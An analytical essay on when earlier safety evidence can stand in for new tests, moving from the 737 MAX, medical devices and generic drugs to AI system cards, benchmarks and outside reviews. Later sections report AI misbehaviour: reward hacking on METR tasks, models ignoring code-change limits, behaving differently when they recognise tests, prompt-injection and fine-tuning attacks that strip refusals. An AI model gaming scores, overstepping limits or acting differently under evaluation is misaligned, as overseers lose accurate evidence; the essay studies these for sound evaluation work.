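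The reasoning about pilots depended on how quickly they would respond. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilots took just over nine seconds, it would move the full 2.5 degrees. The review team found no studies that supported the guidance, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times.

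Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard instead of the more serious "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Bellamy (2019) reports that this rating did not require further analysis of how MCAS might fail. According to AirlineRatings, it also meant that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated false activations in a flight simulator.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that the crashes killed 346 people. Indonesian investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, the pilots and a parts supplier for the first crash, so the outdated assessment was one of several causes.

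The FAA could not easily have noticed that the assessment was out of date. A government inquiry found that Boeing had submitted no documents detailing the 2016 change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers didn't. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that one of these engineers had reviewed the safety assessment and recommended giving Boeing oversight of the system without knowing that MCAS had become more powerful.

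An updated assessment might still have missed the danger. Boeing had taken its assumptions about how pilots would respond to a faulty sensor from earlier aircraft and never formally validated them for an aircraft with MCAS. If engineers had updated the figures for stabiliser movement but kept the assumed four-second pilot response, they would have repeated the most important mistake.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, finds that Boeing and the FAA mostly followed the official process. It blames guidance that dealt poorly with new technology in existing models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly concluded that the Changed Product Rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects or how people would interact with them.

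### Generic drugs

A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials, because the FDA relies on its earlier finding that the brand-name drug is safe and effective. The generic must contain the same active ingredient in the same strength and form, but it can have different inactive ingredients and a different manufacturing process. These differences can affect how quickly and completely the drug reaches the blood, so the company usually has to compare the two products in a bioequivalence study.

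In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic and the brand-name drug at different times, in random order. Researchers take repeated blood samples and calculate the total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration. For each measure, they estimate the ratio of the generic's average to the brand's, with a 90% confidence interval. To pass, the whole interval must usually lie between 80% and 125%. (The limits are symmetrical as ratios, because 1/0.8 is 1.25.)

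The limits apply to the whole interval, so the test is stricter than simply allowing a generic to deliver up to 20% less of the drug than the brand, or 25% more. A generic whose true ratio was exactly 80% would have at most about a 5% chance of passing. Suppose there are 24 volunteers, and each person's exposure to the same product typically varies by 20% between occasions. The interval extends about 10% either side of the measured ratio, so the measured ratio must be between about 88% and 113%. If exposure varies by 40%, it must be between about 97% and 103%. Even an identical product would usually fail that by chance, so the company would need more volunteers.

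The test has limits:

- It compares averages, so it doesn't guarantee that every patient will respond to the two products in the same way.
- It compares each generic with the brand. Two generics at 90% and 110% could both pass, and a patient who switched from one to the other would get 22% more of the drug. Regulators set narrower limits for some drugs where a small change in dose is dangerous.
- Blood levels reveal less about drugs that act locally, such as many creams and inhalers, so these may need other tests.
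- If the original trials missed a rare side effect, the bioequivalence study will miss it too. It adds evidence about delivery and none about whether the active ingredient is safe.

The FDA also approved a 300 mg generic of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL based on a bioequivalence study of the 150 mg tablet. After patients complained, the FDA sponsored a study of the 300 mg tablet, which found that it was not bioequivalent to the brand. The product left the market in 2012.

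Makers of generic drugs normally compare their products with the same reference drug, whereas device makers can compare theirs with the latest product in a long line. If each generic only had to match the one before it, and each delivered 5% less of the drug than the last, every comparison would look acceptable, but the tenth generic would deliver about 40% less than the original without anyone having compared the two.

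### When does the old evidence still apply?

| Product | Earlier evidence | What changed | Test of the change before approval or first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 guidance unit | Equipment tests and flights on Ariane 4 | The rocket's trajectory | Feasible, but nobody ran it |
| ASR XL hip | Clearance of earlier hips and parts | The combination of features | No clinical trial |
| Transvaginal mesh | Clearance of a hernia mesh | The part of the body | No clinical trials found |
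| 737 MAX flight control | Safety assessment of high-speed MCAS | Low-speed use, and over four times the stabiliser movement | Flight tests, but no updated safety assessment |
| Generic drug | Trials of the brand-name drug | Inactive ingredients and manufacturing | Bioequivalence study, normally required |

Most of the original evidence for a generic drug concerns what the active ingredient does in the body, and that ingredient stays the same. The change affects delivery, which the new study measures directly. The change to MCAS affected how far a false activation could move the stabiliser, which is what Boeing had assessed. The mesh makers' evidence of strength was still accurate but was little use for judging erosion.

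Conditions of use matter as much as the product. Ariane 5's guidance unit was practically the same as Ariane 4's, but the rocket around it had changed. An engineer who listed only the changes to the unit would have found almost nothing to worry about. An analysis of changes to the product alone, like the one software developers write to extend a Common Criteria certificate, can therefore miss the problem. Generic drugs avoid most of this risk because patients take them for the same illnesses, and at the same doses, as the original. A developer who applies one AI model's safety result to a later model has to consider changes in both the model and its conditions of use.

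The requirement for bridging evidence is probably the most important difference, because it can correct a wrong judgement about the other two. A generic drug maker may believe that a new coating won't affect absorption, but still has to measure it. The Ariane engineers believed their variable had a large margin of safety, and no rule required them to check it.

### The case for relying on earlier approvals

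Regulators have good reasons to accept equivalence. Patients would gain little from another large trial of an active ingredient that doctors have prescribed for twenty years, and some participants might get a placebo instead of a treatment known to work. Without those trials, generics reach patients sooner and cost much less. Device makers often change a handle, a battery or a screw, and a two-year trial of each change could take longer than the product stays on sale. In comments on the mesh findings published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, one expert acknowledged that long trials are expensive and could delay effective new devices, but warned against assuming that new devices are better.

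Reuse can also be safer than starting again. A new guidance unit for Ariane 5 would have had new faults, while Ariane 4's had already worked in flight. Boeing argued that keeping the 737 MAX similar to the NG would avoid confusing pilots who moved between them, although some airlines and pilots were new to the 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with helping to achieve a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Many of those flights were on aircraft that, like the 737 NG, were developed from older models.

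We also can't use these cases to estimate how often carrying over an approval goes wrong, because they are famous for having failed. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year through 510(k), and most never cause a scandal. The stricter route, full premarket approval, wouldn't necessarily have caught the ASR hip's faults. Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip's ancestry, points out in UCSF's *Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even this route doesn't always involve randomised trials.

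The defence is convincing for small changes to products that people will use in the same way. It is much weaker for a hernia mesh used in a different part of the body or a joint with a new combination of features. Some bridging evidence is also more expensive to get. Testing Ariane's guidance unit on a turntable would have cost little compared with losing a rocket, but a trial large enough to detect the hip's problems would have been slow and expensive. For such implants, a regulator could limit early sales and require every patient to join a register, which would produce some of the same evidence while exposing fewer people.

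The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that the depth of assessment be proportional to a change's effect on the whole aircraft. The recommendation is sensible, but somebody has to estimate that effect before doing the assessment. Boeing judged that extending MCAS to low speeds was not critical, so a proportional rule based on that judgment would have required very little assessment. The generic-drug rule is safer because the company must normally run the study even if it expects no difference.

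## Can one model's safety results stand in for another's?

AI developers change their products much more often than drug or aircraft makers do. Between 7 April and 1 September 2026, Anthropic published at least seven system cards for new Claude models. Its most thorough tests for biological and chemical risk need people as well as software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes June tests in which five three-person teams worked on a biological attack scenario and ten PhD chemists worked on a chemical one. Six biologists, each working with an AI specialist, also spent 16 hours on a crop-disease problem. Repeating these tests for every release would be slow and expensive, so developers sometimes carry over results from an earlier or related model.

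An upper-bound argument for applying an earlier model's safety results to a new model is that the earlier model was safe enough and the new one is no more capable in any way that matters. A similarity argument is only that the two models are close. The new model might then be slightly more dangerous, so the earlier one must have passed with room to spare. If the earlier model scored 30% against a danger threshold of 50%, a new model within five points of it is also below the threshold. If the earlier model scored 47%, the new one might not be. An upper-bound argument doesn't need this margin, but it works only if the developer has ranked the two models correctly.

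Either way, any doubt about the old model also applies to the new one. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the old model was safe and a 90% chance that the new one is no more capable. The upper-bound argument then guarantees only an 85% chance that the new model is safe, because either assumption could be wrong.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date. A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, was weaker overall, and Anthropic relied on this to shorten its testing. Anthropic reran five automated biology tests but did no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and no uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's work.

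To assess Opus 4.8's chemical weapons risk, Anthropic relied on experts' earlier tests of Mythos Preview. The experts had found that Mythos Preview was good at summarizing the literature but occasionally made errors that would cause an attack to fail. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8's chemical risk to be "bounded by these prior findings". It had also concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace Anthropic's own researchers, and it applied that conclusion to Opus 4.8 without repeating its staff survey. It did collect new examples of Opus 4.8's mistakes from a sample of about 5,600 internal sessions.

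Most of the scores support ranking Opus 4.8 below Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on a virology test that includes images, compared with 0.57 for Mythos Preview, and lower overall on two long virology tasks. Of nine general life-science tests, it did worse on seven, tied on one and did better on one. But only one of the tests that Anthropic cites for the chemical bound was about chemistry. The rest of that argument assumes that a model weaker at biology won't be stronger at making chemical weapons, which is likely but not certain.

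Opus 4.8 also beat Mythos Preview on two of the biological risk tests:

- In a test of getting DNA orders past the screening that gene-synthesis companies use, the grader recorded success for seven of ten pathogens with Opus 4.8 and none with Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the grading script wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, the test can't show which model is better. Anthropic says it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.
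- In a test of predicting how well RNA sequences work, Opus 4.8's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.786 with the true values, against 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic then added a measure that covers only the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214.

Anthropic justified the new measure on the grounds that a laboratory would make only the most promising sequences. That reason is sensible, but Anthropic seems to have added the measure because Opus 4.8 had come out ahead on the old one. An analyst who can choose the measure after seeing the scores will often find one that supports the expected ranking. The new measure became better evidence when Anthropic used it again on later models.

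Anthropic had meanwhile reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons that could cause catastrophes far worse than past ones. The new wording covers models that can replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though the new threshold looks harder to reach.

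The change makes little difference to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview was below the old threshold and Opus 4.8 is weaker, Opus 4.8 is below it too. The change matters more for Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below the new threshold while saying that, without safeguards, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds close to the old threshold's wording. A reader who saw "below CB-2" in each card could assume that Anthropic had held the models to the same standard.

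### Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, again omits red-teaming and uplift trials, this time because Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be the stronger model. This omission is harder to defend because Anthropic had called its finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. With so little margin, Anthropic needed to show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, not just similar to it.

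The automated tests did not show this. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology test with images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5. Opus 5 also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether modified viral shells would assemble. It did modestly better on the RNA task, though Mythos 5 was slightly ahead on most RNA measures when both models could build on earlier attempts. The comparison also somewhat favored Opus 5, because Anthropic tested several versions of it and reported the highest score on each test.

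Anthropic cited a small experiment to break the near-tie. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. It had to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 made one attempt and delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, at different effort settings. In one, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced nothing.

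If the two models were equally likely to succeed and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was Mythos 5's, so three runs alone are very weak evidence. Opus 5 failed because it got stuck checking its own work, which a better harness or an attentive user might have prevented. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't run these experiments at scale, but it saw the same habit in Opus 5's other work. A few more runs with the final version of Opus 5 would have provided bridging evidence with little effort.

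The ranking affected the safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with new classifiers (programs that detect risky requests) to restrict advanced biology research. It gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protection as the older Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 were no more dangerous than Mythos 5, that would justify the same protection as Fable 5, but Anthropic needed good evidence that Opus 5 was substantially less dangerous to justify giving it less.

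### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to everyone. Some safety results therefore apply to both, while others depend on the safeguards.

Results about what the model can do without its safeguards apply to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They include the uplift trials and the finding that the model can't replace Anthropic's senior researchers. Anthropic says this finding "does not rest on a bound inherited from a more capable prior model", because Mythos 5 was its most capable model and Anthropic tested it directly against the threshold. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also infers that Fable 5's alignment will be similar to Mythos 5's. This inference is reasonable for the model's own behaviour,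 and the system card also reports some investigations with Fable 5's safeguards on.

In cybersecurity, however, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers instead when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request. This switch is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but a company that connects its own software to Fable 5 gets a refusal by default and can decide what to do next. A test in the app therefore doesn't show exactly what happens in another company's product.

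The switch also makes the evidence for Fable 5's safety depend partly on tests of a third model. Someone who asks Fable 5 a sensitive chemistry question may get an answer from Opus 4.8, whose chemical risk Anthropic inferred from tests of Mythos Preview. In the earlier example, adding a second inference as uncertain as the first would lower the guaranteed probability from 85% to 75%.

A model's safeguards can change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it because the company had replaced the safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI systems. Results for the old safeguard no longer applied to the product, but every result about the weights still did.

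Even results reported under a single model name can be carried over from another version. The experts who tested "Mythos 5" for biological and chemical risk generally used an earlier version whose training to refuse harmful requests had been removed. Anthropic expected the final model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare the two directly. It could easily have checked this by running the same automated tests on both.

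OpenAI has applied safety results from one setting of a model to another. Its "pro" settings use parallel test-time compute, which means using more computing power to pursue several lines of work at once before answering. For GPT-5, OpenAI treated results from the standard reasoning model as "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not rerun the evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally applies the same reasoning, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where the setting might affect the risk or the safeguards needed.

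Extra computing power matters most for difficult tasks. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, eight independent attempts will include at least one success 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). A system that could recognize the successful attempt would be far more dangerous than the 10% figure suggests, but the extra attempts would help much less if it couldn't.

| New model or setting | Source of the carried-over results | What the developer did not repeat | What it tested afresh |
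|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking-pro | The same model with less computing power | The safety evaluations in question | None of those evaluations |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | The same model with less computing power | Most safety evaluations | Cases where the setting might matter |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview, a stronger model | Expert red-teaming, uplift trials and a staff survey | Automated biology tests, and examples of research mistakes |
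| Claude Opus 5 | Mythos 5, with similar automated scores | Expert red-teaming and uplift trials | Automated biology tests and a small protein-design experiment |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mythos 5, with the same weights | Most tests of underlying abilities | The safeguards, and some behaviour with them on |

### When a conclusion changes later

Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model's own misaligned actions, as "very low". It did so partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and found nothing more worrying in Opus 5. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated this risk as "low". Anthropic had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

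If new evidence weakens the original finding, it also weakens every conclusion that relied on it. Surgical meshes cleared based on ProteGen stayed on the market after ProteGen was withdrawn. Anthropic has a better way to update such conclusions, because it regularly publishes a Risk Report covering all of its models at the time. But a customer who reads only the July card won't see the revision. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic also repeated the human-run biology and chemistry tests instead of carrying over the June results.

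### Does safety follow capability?

A model's results on tests of dangerous knowledge can serve as an upper bound for a less capable model, because a model that knows less can usually help an attacker less. This reasoning fails for properties that don't increase steadily with capability, such as honesty or resistance to manipulation.

Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file the model will read, show that one model's safety results can be a poor guide to another's. When the models were operating a computer with their safeguards on, attackers who could keep trying succeeded about 14% of the time against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 21% against Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was by far the easiest to attack, even though its capability lies between that of the other two. Anthropic had to test each model to discover this, because neither averaging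 the other two models' results nor using them as bounds would have predicted it.

Newer versions can also behave slightly worse. OpenAI took records of its staff using AI coding agents, cut each one off partway, and had both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue from the same point. An automated monitor rated the results. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, such as ignoring limits on which code it could change. Nearly all the misbehaviour was minor, and the rate at the second-highest severity level was 0.01% for both models. This method is close to a bioequivalence study, but it could still miss behaviour that appears only in situations the old records don't contain.

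Even a little fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can undo safety results. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful request. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals, although less severely.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for or been told about. On questions unrelated to coding, the new model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a security class, didn't show this effect. The questions were chosen to bring out the effect,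 so 20% isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday use. But the fine-tuning changed behaviour well outside coding, and comparing the two models' capabilities would probably have missed the change.

Tools can change how models compare. In the viral-shell test, the score is the chance that a model ranks a working sequence above a non-working one. Working from reasoning alone, Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 and Mythos Preview 0.837. With help from a specialized protein model, they scored 0.831 and 0.844, so the gap shrank by two-thirds. These are averages of only eight attempts, and the difference may be partly chance. Still, a developer who ranks models without tools should check the ranking again with them.

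Removing safeguards has the largest effect. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% with safeguards off and 1.0% with them on. The higher score is the relevant one for judging what a thief could do with stolen weights, while the lower score applies to ordinary users but not to someone who has found a way around the safeguards.

An upper bound can also fail because people use the new model differently. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to the public but had restricted access to Mythos Preview. It therefore had to consider extra risks, such as the model undermining government decisions or research at other AI companies. As with Ariane 5, the earlier result could be accurate and still not cover the new conditions.

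### When must a developer test again?

Anthropic used to require comprehensive testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it, as it explained when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. The policy's two triggers were a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training, and six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

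Under the current rule, as described in the June 2026 card, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The rule does not require particular tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, although it is the most capable Sonnet yet.

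The new comparison could allow gradual drift, as a long chain of medical-device predicates can. If Anthropic publishes an analysis of a model it hasn't fully tested, that model seems to become part of the baseline for the next one. Anthropic's older rule largely avoided this by comparing each model with the last one it had comprehensively tested.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers changes in how people can use an existing model. Letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its weights can require a new assessment if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework also covers small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if their abilities increase unexpectedly.

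Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 framework calls for an assessment when a new frontier model is first released outside the company, and another if a later version of that model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The EU's code of practice has a separate rule for models similar to ones already assessed.

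OpenAI's trigger for changes in use is especially valuable because a trigger based only on capability would miss the fine-tuning effects that Betley and colleagues found.

Capability triggers also require some testing, since a developer can't know whether a model is more capable without measuring it. Anthropic usually runs automated tests on every model and saves human trials for those that advance the frontier. This works if the automated tests can distinguish the models. When they can't, as with Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the developer should run the human trials or apply the stricter safeguards.

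Applying one model's safety warning to another takes less evidence than applying a reassurance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, including the fastest and cheapest. If OpenAI is wrong about that model, users will face some unnecessary restrictions. Similarly, Anthropic applies its protections against known chemical and biological weapons to Opus 5 partly because it had already applied them to Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model.

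### Old questions in new benchmarks

Publishers reuse tests as well as results. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded AI companies in its 2025 AI Safety Index partly on their models' scores on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark. HELM Safety combines five older tests, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The Stanford team ran the models itself, so its scores were new, but the index republished those scores. Someone who cites HarmBench, HELM Safety and the index as three sources may be counting the same questions three times.

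System cards also republish scores. Anthropic says its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, so an OpenAI score in an Anthropic table is usually not a second measurement. It also may not be comparable with the score beside it. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, has 500 tasks, but OpenAI reported results on 477 of them for a long time, while Anthropic used all 500.

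Safety test sets also borrow individual questions. The best-known example is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Its released list contains 520 harmful requests, but researchers soon noticed that many were near-duplicates and that 24 asked for bomb-making instructions. If a model's answers to those 24 have a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent questions is 24/(1 + 23 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

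Later benchmarks kept some of these requests. JailbreakBench (2024) has 100 harmful behaviours, of which 18 came from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 were new. StrongREJECT (2024) also took some of its 313 prompts from earlier collections, including AdvBench. OpenAI then based a test for its system cards on StrongREJECT. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it replaced that test with longer, more realistic conversations from red-teaming. Some requests from 2023 may therefore have influenced safety scores under several benchmark names until early 2026.

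Developers can more easily prepare a model for old questions, on purpose or by accident, because those questions have been on the internet for years. Suppose a model has learned to refuse all 45 of JailbreakBench's borrowed requests but refuses only 60% of the 55 new ones. It then refuses 45 + 33 of the 100 requests, for an overall score of 78%. If a regulator compares that with a perfect score on AdvBench, part of the apparent agreement comes from the shared questions.

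Shared questions are still useful because they let researchers compare the results of different attacks directly. A benchmark's publisher can keep this benefit by reporting results on borrowed and new questions separately. In the example, readers would then see 100% on the borrowed questions and 60% on the new ones.

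## Does an outside rerun or review verify the developer's result?

If a laboratory reuses a developer's questions, any faults in them carry over to its own test. The term "external testing" can mean anything from repeating a whole evaluation to advising the staff who designed it.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, and includes the reruns, methodology reviews and holistic reviews described earlier. In robustness testing, assessors choose their own methods, either to measure what the model can do or to attack its safeguards. In supplementation, outside specialists help the developer design or run its tests.

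| Outside work | Errors it can expose | Errors it inherits or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Bad luck, typing errors, invented scores, settings the developer didn't document | Faulty tasks, a faulty grader, weak elicitation in a shared harness |
| Methodology review | Tasks that measure the wrong thing, gaps in coverage, a poor scoring rule | Bugs that appear only when the test runs, false records |
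| Holistic review | Weak inferences, unstated assumptions, selective use of data | Errors in the data, and anything the developer left out |
| Assessor's own tests | Most faults in the developer's tasks, grader and harness | A model that behaves differently when tested, or a version unlike the released one |
| Assessor's own attacks | Ways around the safeguards | Attacks that no tester thought of |
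| Supplementation | Gaps in the developer's expertise | Mistakes the developer makes later in running or interpreting the test |

Supplementing an evaluation doesn't verify it. A virologist who helps write a biology test probably improves it, but someone else would then have to check the virologist's work. If a system card lists the virologist among its outside experts, readers could easily think the virologist's involvement verified the test.

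According to the Forum, assessors seldom rerun everything and more often choose results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Assessors who copy the developer's software also copy its bugs. If they instead rebuild the software from the written procedure and get a different score, somebody has made a mistake or left something out of the documentation.

Even for chance errors, a rerun on the same tasks is of limited help, because it averages out luck in the attempts but not in the developer's choice of tasks. Suppose the attempts contribute an uncertainty of 2 percentage points and the choice of tasks contributes 3, for a combined uncertainty of 3.6. Averaging the original score with a rerun on the same tasks would lower this only to 3.3, while averaging it with a run on fresh tasks of the same kind would lower it to 2.5.

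### Rerunning a broken test

In each of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model writes code to solve a real problem from an open-source project, and automated tests check the code. "Verified" refers to a 2024 screening in which professional software developers checked the tasks for OpenAI.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 benchmark tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16% of the benchmark was faulty. The audited tasks were the most likely to be faulty, so we can't apply the 59.4% to the rest. If all the other tests were sound, a model that always wrote correct code but failed those 82 tasks would score about 84%. Any laboratory that reran the benchmark would confirm that score.

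The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which tends to raise scores. The other fault tends to lower them, and nobody can tell from a score how far the two cancel out.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. OpenAI's own models take these tests, so its audits were not third-party work. They still revealed more about the tasks than an independent laboratory's rerun could have, because the auditors examined the tasks directly.

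Both benchmarks measure coding skill, which is not a safety property, but a test of hacking ability could contain the same faults.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

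Both scores are valid. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and 62.7% is the right figure for that purpose. The 99.9% figure is the right one for judging what Astra can do with good software around it.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction. It recommends that evaluators comparing systems fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and choose the harness or set of harnesses in advance. For finding out whether a model has a capability at all, it recommends the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build.

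For dangerous capabilities, the second purpose usually matters more. If an outside laboratory reruns a hacking evaluation with a simple harness, a low score might show only that the model does badly with poor tools, even if the laboratory reports that it confirmed the developer's finding of low risk. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated computer networks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, and OpenAI advises evaluators to call such a result a lower bound.

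If an outside score differs from the developer's, a regulator has to compare the harnesses and budgets before deciding that either party was wrong.

### Does cheating count?

METR, a non-profit research group, measures how well AI models work without help. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

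Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A model's success rate depends on how the evaluator counts these attempts. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed by doing the work, 30 succeed by reward hacking and 20 fail. Its success rate is 50% if reward hacking counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% (50 of 70) if the evaluator excludes those attempts.

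All three rates are derived results from one set of records, and they don't contradict one another.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the claim is about tasks the model completed honestly, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Reporting only this count is therefore incautious when a low score is meant to reassure. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two longer horizons mainly show how much the estimate depends on how cheating is counted.

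Finding the cheating also takes work. OpenAI's guidance gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose measured time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successful attempts and disqualified those that relied on reward hacking. An outside laboratory that reran the tasks and trusted the automatic scores would probably have confirmed the 13-hour figure.

### When outsiders choose the method

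Assessors who use their own methods avoid many of these shared faults, but they usually still depend on the developer for something. When AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, they built their own harness and found a single attack method that worked across the malicious requests, but OpenAI had supplied those requests.

AISI's use of OpenAI's list of requests hardly weakens its finding, because a successful attack is real no matter who wrote the request. If AISI had found no successful attack, its result would have been weaker evidence, because it would have covered only the requests OpenAI had chosen.

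An outside test can also be harder to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

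If models behave better when they recognise a test, evaluators with different staff, tasks and harnesses could all get the same misleading result. Hiring another laboratory won't remove this correlated error. Apollo noticed the problem only because it could read the model's reasoning. If it had seen just the answers, it would have reported only the reassuring part of the result.

### A survey of 16 employees

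Some outside work involves no new testing. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

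METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level.
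- Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the other 11.
- Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

Checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. If two of the five employees and two of the other 11 had misread the question, Anthropic would have corrected only the mistakes that made its model look more dangerous. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure.

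METR concluded that the evidence did not establish Anthropic's claim, but it agreed with the claim for other reasons. It relied on its own earlier tests of Claude models and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. A reader who learned only that METR agreed might think that METR had found the survey sound.

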